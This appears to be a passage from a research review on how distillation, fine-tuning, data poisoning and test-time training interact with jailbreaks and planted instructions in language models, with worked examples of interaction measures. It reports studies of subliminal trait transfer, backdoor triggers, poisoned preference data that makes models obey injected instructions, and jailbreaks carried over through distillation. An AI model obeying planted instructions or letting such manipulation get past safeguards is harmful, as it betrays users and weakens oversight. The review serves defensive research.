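Removing the teacher's vector while the teacher wrote the numbers kept almost all of the preference from reaching the student. Undoing the change along the student's own vector after training removed more than half of the preference. These results are stronger evidence that the vectors caused the effect than the similarity alone is, although they leave part of the student's preference unexplained.

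The explanation also predicts which traits will spread. Blank and colleagues tested preferences for 16 animals and found that a preference was more likely to pass to the student when the teacher's vector worked well on the original model. For four animals, adding the vector had no effect, and the student didn't learn the preference.

Transfer between different models is weak, possibly because they can represent the same idea with different activations, so the same trait affects the numbers they write differently. An OLMo model steered with its own vector for a trait became worse at predicting numbers that a Qwen model had written with the same trait.

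*Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) describes earlier research that traced the signal to rare "divergence tokens", places where teachers with different traits would predict different tokens. Ignoring those tokens in training mostly prevented transfer. This is compatible with the steering-vector explanation, which describes what the student learns from those tokens.

A single steering vector doesn't explain everything a student learns from its teacher. Dubiński and colleagues trained a teacher to count letters in text, then trained a student on its answers to unrelated instructions. The student's counting accuracy rose from 27.3 to 59.8 percent, while the best steering vector they could find raised accuracy only to 48.8 percent. On counts higher than any in the teacher's training, the student got 11.1 percent right and the steered model got none. They tested a vector at only one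 layer, so several vectors might do better.

### How fragile is the effect?

In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argue that subliminal learning depends on particular training settings. In their experiments, a preference transferred most strongly at middle values of LoRA's rank, which determines how many weights LoRA adds. The transfer was weaker at low and high ranks and disappeared when they trained all the weights.

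The system prompt mattered just as much. Researchers used Qwen's default system prompt while training a Qwen model on number sequences from a teacher model that preferred wolves. When tested with the same prompt, the student mentioned wolves in up to 50.4 percent of its answers. With an empty system prompt, the highest rate was 13.1 percent, not far above the original model's 8.9 percent.

Nief and colleagues conclude that this makes subliminal learning an unreliable way to pass on behaviour. But calling it an "artifact" goes too far, because Tang and colleagues found transfer in a small Pythia model even when they trained all its weights. Mansurov and colleagues also trained all the weights, and their student models, which learned only from number sequences, improved on a science test that their teachers had been trained on.

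The trait's dependence on the prompt also means that an ordinary safety test could miss it, as with conditional misalignment. A developer who tests a student without the system prompt used in its training might conclude that it inherited nothing.

### Finding a trait without knowing what it is

Most proposed defences require the developer to know which trait to look for. Egan and colleagues instead have the teacher produce datasets for several tasks. They then fine-tune a separate copy of the base model on each dataset. The useful skills in each dataset vary with the task, but an inherited trait should change all the copies in much the same way.

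For any direction in the weights, they measure

inconsistency = variance of the change across datasets / (average change)².

Suppose three copies move 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 units in one direction and 1, 5 and 9 units in another. The average change is larger in the second direction, but its inconsistency is 0.43, compared with 0.007 for the first. The method gives more weight to the first direction, which is more consistent and so more likely to represent the trait.

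A developer can then exaggerate that direction to see what behaviour it produces, and remove the direction if the behaviour is unwanted. In tests with animal preferences, removing it suppressed the trait and had almost no effect on the models' task performance. But the method always finds some direction, even when there is no trait. It could also miss behaviour that spreads unevenly across tasks, which may include backdoors.

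### When distillation makes jailbreaks transfer

Distillation can also put the teacher at risk, because it makes the student's weaknesses more predictive of the teacher's.

Angell and colleagues' comparison of finished models, described earlier, couldn't show whether similar internal representations cause jailbreaks to transfer, so they also used distillation to make models from different families more alike. The teachers supplied only answers to harmless prompts.

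Similarity rose most between a Gemma teacher and a Qwen student, from 0.28 to 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 1. It rose by 0.10 to 0.12 in the other two pairs. In all three pairs, jailbreaks that worked well on the student became more likely to work on the teacher, whether they came from a fixed collection or were newly developed on the student.

Angell and colleagues conclude that jailbreaks exploit the way models represent text, and not only the gaps left by safety training on too narrow a range of examples. If the student represents a prompt as the teacher does, a disguise that gets a harmful request past one model will often work on the other. Training the student on the teacher's harmless answers can contribute to this similarity, because models use many of the same representations for harmless and harmful requests.

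The experiment is better evidence of a causal link than the comparison between finished models, but besides changing how similar the student is to the teacher, distillation can change which jailbreaks work on the student. If only unusually strong jailbreaks still worked after distillation, they might be more successful against any model, not just the teacher. Testing the same jailbreaks on an unrelated third model would help to separate the effect of similarity from the effect of jailbreak strength.

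The finding means that when a company sells access to a model, others may be able to learn about the model's weaknesses even if it refuses harmful requests and its weights are private. Angell and colleagues recommend adding separate classifiers to check the model's inputs and outputs. A student trained on the model's answers wouldn't necessarily reproduce the classifiers' weaknesses, and the company could update the classifiers without retraining the model.

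## When training weaknesses and manipulative inputs combine

A flaw in a model's weights may do little harm until someone sends a prompt that exploits it, and a prompt that fails on one model may work on another with a different training history. Sometimes a flaw and a manipulative prompt together do more harm than the sum of their separate effects. To show this, researchers need to test a model with ordinary training and one with altered training, each with both plain and manipulative inputs.

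The simplest measure compares how much the manipulative input adds in each model:

interaction = (both − training only) − (input only − neither).

Each term is an attack success rate. "Training only" is the altered model's rate on plain inputs, and "input only" is the ordinary model's rate on manipulative inputs.

Suppose the museum chatbot reveals the answer to the treasure hunt 5 percent of the time when visitors ask plainly and 20 percent when they ask for a play about it. The museum then trains it on ordinary visitor conversations, and the rate for plain questions rises to 15 percent. If asking for a play now works 30 percent of the time, the interaction is (30 − 15) − (20 − 5) = 0 points, so the two effects add. If it works 60 percent of the time, the interaction is (60 − 15) − (20 − 5) = 30 points, so the training and the trick reinforce each other.

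### Percentage points, ratios and odds

Whether two effects reinforce each other can depend on the scale. Medical researchers face the same problem when they test two treatments in one trial. Walter and Belo (2023), in *Design and analysis of factorial clinical trials*, define the interaction in percentage points, as above, and in two other ways. One uses ratios:

(both × neither) / (training only × input only).

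The other uses odds in the same formula, meaning the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. A 20 percent success rate, for example, has odds of 0.25. On both scales, 1 means no interaction, and a higher number means that the effects reinforce each other.

The table keeps the chatbot's first three rates at 5, 20 and 15 percent and varies the fourth:

| Rate with both | Interaction in points | Using ratios | Using odds |
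|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| 40% | +10 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| 60% | +30 | 1.00 | 1.79 |

At 40 percent, the effects reinforce each other when measured in percentage points, but not when measured as ratios or odds. All of these answers are correct. According to *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data*, if two factors both influence an outcome, there is always at least one scale on which the size of one factor's effect depends on the other factor.

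Odds reflect how a model generates words more closely than percentage points do. A model gives each possible token a score and converts the scores into probabilities. If it has only two options, complying and refusing, adding a fixed amount to the score for complying multiplies the odds by a fixed factor. In the example, the play multiplies the odds by 4.75 and the training multiplies them by 3.35. Together they give a success rate of 46 percent, 16 points more than adding the two effects predicts. A moderate interaction measured in percentage points therefore doesn't show that the training made the model especially sensitive to the trick.

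Percentage points are still the better guide to damage, because they show how many more harmful answers people will get. A study that reports all four rates lets readers use either scale.

### Rates near 0 and 100 percent

An interaction is hard to interpret when one of the rates is already near 0 or 100 percent. If the altered chatbot reveals the answer to 95 percent of plain questions, asking for a play can add at most 5 points, whereas it added 15 points on the original chatbot. The interaction would be −10 or lower even if asking for a play were as persuasive as before.

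Odds account for the limited room success rates have to change near 0 and 100 percent, but they become unstable there. With 50 requests, 49 successes give odds of 49, and 50 successes give infinite odds. If no attack works in the other three tests, the odds formula divides by zero.

Allowing many attempts can create the same problem. If one success in ten independent attempts is enough to count, the rates of 5, 20, 15 and 60 percent become about 40, 89, 80 and 100 percent. The interaction changes from +30 to −29 percentage points, although the model is the same.

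The four rates also need to count success in the same way, as Chouldechova and colleagues argue for any comparison of attack success rates.

### Training that raises compliance everywhere

The earlier experiments showed that benign fine-tuning can have this effect. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) reports harmfulness scores of 0.20 to 0.30, on a scale from 0 to 1, for three models fine-tuned on Dolly and tested without a jailbreak. *TamperBench* (2026) also found higher scores after benign fine-tuning.

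Harmfulness scores reflect the quality of an answer as well as the model's willingness to give it. In *TamperBench*, instruction-tuned Llama 3 models usually scored as more harmful after tampering than their base versions did, but refused about as often. The instruction-tuned models seem to have written better answers, so a higher score doesn't always mean that training weakened refusal more.

Yong and Bach's experiment on restoring refusals allows a full comparison, with the repaired reasoning model as the ordinary one and the unrepaired model as the altered one. Supplying the start of the reply raised the success rate by 9.7 points for the repaired model and 11.9 points for the unrepaired one. The interaction is the difference between these increases, only 2.2 points, which could easily be chance. Calculated with odds, it is 0.87, where a value below 1 means a smaller effect on the unrepaired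 model. For rewording the requests, the interaction is −3.5 points. The missing safety training did great damage, but there is no sign that it made the model more sensitive to these manipulations. However, the unrepaired model already complied with plain requests at a high rate, so the manipulations had little room to increase it.

### Training that creates a behaviour with a cue

A planted backdoor may have no visible effect until its trigger appears. The model that Souly and colleagues trained to switch from English to German is one example, and the agent backdoor that ran an attacker's command is a more dangerous one. If the altered model behaves normally without the trigger and the trigger does nothing to an ordinary model, the first three rates are zero, so the interaction equals the fourth.

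Accidental cues can produce the same pattern. When Dubiński and colleagues retested GPT-4.1 models trained on insecure code meant for teaching, only the combination of that training and prompts framed as class preparation produced a noticeable number of misaligned answers, so almost the whole effect depends on having both.

The experiment doesn't fully show what the models learned, because the secure-code data lacked the teaching context. Training another group of models on secure code with that context would show whether the insecure code was necessary.

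An average can also hide large differences between questions. In the team's experiment with mixtures of insecure code and good chat answers, GPT-4o's average misalignment under the coding prompt rose with the share of insecure code. But on some questions, misalignment was highest at a middle share and fell at higher shares. To check this, the team trained six models at each of three shares, and the differences were too large to be noise. A tester who used only one or two questions could reach the wrong conclusion about how the data and the cue combine.

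### Training that magnifies a prompt

Training can also strengthen a manipulation that already works some of the time. In *Enhancing Prompt Injection Attacks to LLMs via Poisoning Alignment*, Shao, Liu and colleagues (2024) added 100 poisoned examples to 1,000 ordinary preference-tuning examples. The poisoned examples taught models to favour planted instructions over the user's, the opposite of what Meta-SecAlign teaches. They then tested the models on 49 combinations of a user's task and a planted task.

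In Llama 3 8B, the average success of planted instructions on a strict measure rose from 0.39 after clean training to 0.66 after poisoned training. The measure runs from 0 to 1 and requires the model to do the planted task correctly and not do the user's task. A looser measure, which counts the planted task whether or not the model also does the user's task, rose from 0.55 to 0.66. More than half of the increase on the strict measure came from the model abandoning the user's task, and the rest came from it doing the planted task more often.

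The damage seems to come from what the models learned from the examples, not from poisoning in general, since two other kinds of poisoned preference data changed the strict measure by only 0.01 in either direction. The poisoned models also became more vulnerable to styles of injection that weren't in their training, while their scores on general tests hardly changed.

Shao and colleagues didn't report how often the models did the planted task when the prompt didn't contain the planted instruction. That rate was probably close to zero for most tasks, because nothing else in the prompt asked for them. If so, nearly all of the increase comes from the interaction between the training and the planted instruction, but the experiment doesn't measure that interaction directly.

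Murphy, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreak-Tuning*, found that prompts that work better on an unaltered model also tend to be more damaging when combined with fine-tuning. Testing a prompt on an unaltered model may therefore help predict how damaging the combination will be. They caution that they had few data points, especially for prompts that were very effective alone.

### When inputs become training data

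An input can also change a model's weights if someone later trains on what the model wrote in response. Developers often have a model read documents, write questions about them and answer those questions, then use the results to train another model. If a document contains a planted instruction, the first model may obey it while writing the answers, and the prompt injection becomes data poisoning when the second model is trained on them.

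*Self-Study Reconsidered* tested this with 17 kinds of planted instruction, six models and three collections of documents. Without a defence, the answers followed the planted instruction 88 percent of the time on average. Some instructions changed an answer without making it look wrong, so a developer skimming the data might not notice the change.

Splitting documents into overlapping pieces can let an attacker's text influence many training examples, even if it makes up little of the original material. When the researchers inserted 30 copies of a passage across each collection and sampled pieces in the usual way, more than half of the pieces contained at least half of the passage.

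Removing passages that matched a list of suspicious words and patterns cut average compliance to 13 percent and kept nearly all the clean text. A trained classifier cut compliance to 22 percent, and asking a language model to find the planted text cut it only to 66 percent. But an attacker who knew the list could choose different words, so the word-list filter might do worse in practice.

These results concern the training data, and the main experiments didn't train a model on the poisoned answers. Shao and colleagues' results make it plausible that training on such data could make a model more likely to obey planted instructions, but the model might instead learn only the refusals or phrases in the answers. Shao and colleagues also point out that users could deliberately give misleading feedback on a chatbot's replies. If a company trained on those ratings, the users could influence the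 next version without access to its training data.

### Training during use

Some systems use test-time training, in which the model takes a few training steps on the user's prompt or related examples, answers with the changed weights and then discards the changes. The same input therefore acts as both training data and a prompt.

In *Test-Time Training Undermines Safety Guardrails*, Antonelli, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026) tested seven open models on 50 harmful requests. They counted a request as a success if any of ten replies was harmful. Training the models with LoRA on the plain request alone raised the average success rate from 4 to 17 percent. The effect varied with the model and the number of training steps. The success rate for Qwen3 8B rose from 0 to 16 percent after one step but fell to 2 percent after five, while the rate for the 32-billion-parameter version never rose above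 its original 2 percent.

The researchers also trained Llama 3 8B on a few examples supplied by the attacker, and crossed this training with prompts of different strengths:

| Training during use | Plain request | Strong jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 68% |
| One step | At most 4% | 72% |
| Five steps | Near 100% | Near 100% |

After one step, the interaction is between 2 and 6 points. Each of the 50 requests is worth 2 points, so this result is consistent with the two effects simply adding. Walter and Belo warn that trials with this design are often too small to detect interactions. The standard error would be about ten points if each test used different requests. The tests used the same requests, so it is probably somewhat smaller.

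After five steps, the interaction is about −66 points because the training made plain requests work almost every time, leaving the jailbreak little room to raise the success rate. The negative value does not mean that the training protected the model from the jailbreak.

Training during use can also cause the judge to misclassify replies. Antonelli and colleagues found that some models began by agreeing and then wrote gibberish or repeated the prompt. The judge classed all 50 such replies they collected as harmful, so they added a second check and counted only meaningful replies.

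Errors like these can create a false interaction because they occur mainly after the weights change. In the museum example where the effects add, suppose the judge catches 90 percent of successes and wrongly flags 10 percent of failures. If those rates are the same in all four tests, the measured interaction is still zero. If the judge wrongly flags 30 percent of failures only in the test that combines the altered training and the trick, the measured interaction becomes 14 percentage points.

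A company that offers this kind of training can test whether an update has made harmful answers more likely before it lets the model reply. Antonelli and colleagues' detector caught every harmful update in their tests and wrongly flagged at most 2 percent of harmless ones. They didn't test it against attackers who try to evade it, and they expect such attackers could succeed.

Learning during use can sometimes make a model safer. Khattar, Rashid and colleagues (2026), in *Amplification Effects in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, studied a method in which a model writes 64 answers to each question and treats the most common one as correct. Reinforcement learning then rewards answers that match it. The researchers mixed jailbreaks into a stream of mathematics problems and tested the model on other jailbreaks from the same collection. These are the results for Qwen2.5 1.5B:

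| Jailbreak collection | Success before and after mathematics only | Success before and after mathematics and jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| JailbreakV-28k | 22% → 21% | 22% → 10% |
| Jailbreaks developed for Llama 3 8B | 76% → 77% | 82% → 94% |

Khattar and colleagues conclude that the method amplifies what the model already tends to do. Their wider results support this for models that mostly refused, since attack success fell or stayed the same in all 12 cases. Only three cases began with most jailbreaks working. Attack success rose in the one shown here, fell slightly in another, and dropped from 74 to 0 percent in the third.

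The way the system counts votes may explain that drop. It compares only the ends of the answers, and refusals tend to end in the same few words, while the endings of harmful answers vary. If 17 of 64 answers are matching refusals and the other 47 all end differently, refusal wins the vote. The method may therefore amplify the most uniform behaviour, even when it isn't the most common.

Mixing in jailbreaks made the models safer but reduced how much they improved at mathematics. Mixing in 50 ordinary instructions instead of jailbreaks made all three models tested easier to jailbreak, perhaps because the training rewarded following instructions in general.

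### Which combinations have all four measurements

Researchers have measured all four rates for only some of these combinations:

| Change in training | Manipulative input | What researchers measured |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning training without safety examples | Reworded requests or a supplied start to the reply | All four rates |
| Insecure code for teaching | Questions framed as class preparation | All four rates |
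| Poisoned pretraining documents for an agent | A rare trigger string | All four rates |
| Fine-tuning by Murphy and colleagues | Jailbreaks | All four, as harmfulness scores |
| Test-time training on an attacker's examples | A strong jailbreak | All four rates, on 50 requests |
| Poisoned preference data | Planted instructions | Only the rates with planted instructions |
| Ordinary benign fine-tuning | Jailbreaks | Mostly plain requests |
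| Training on answers written from poisoned documents | Planted instructions | The answers, but no model trained on them |

The gap for benign fine-tuning matters most in practice because companies routinely do it. A model that still refuses plain requests after fine-tuning might have become easier to jailbreak, and tests that use only plain requests can't detect that. Developers could check by sending the same requests, in both plain and disguised form, to the model before and after fine-tuning.
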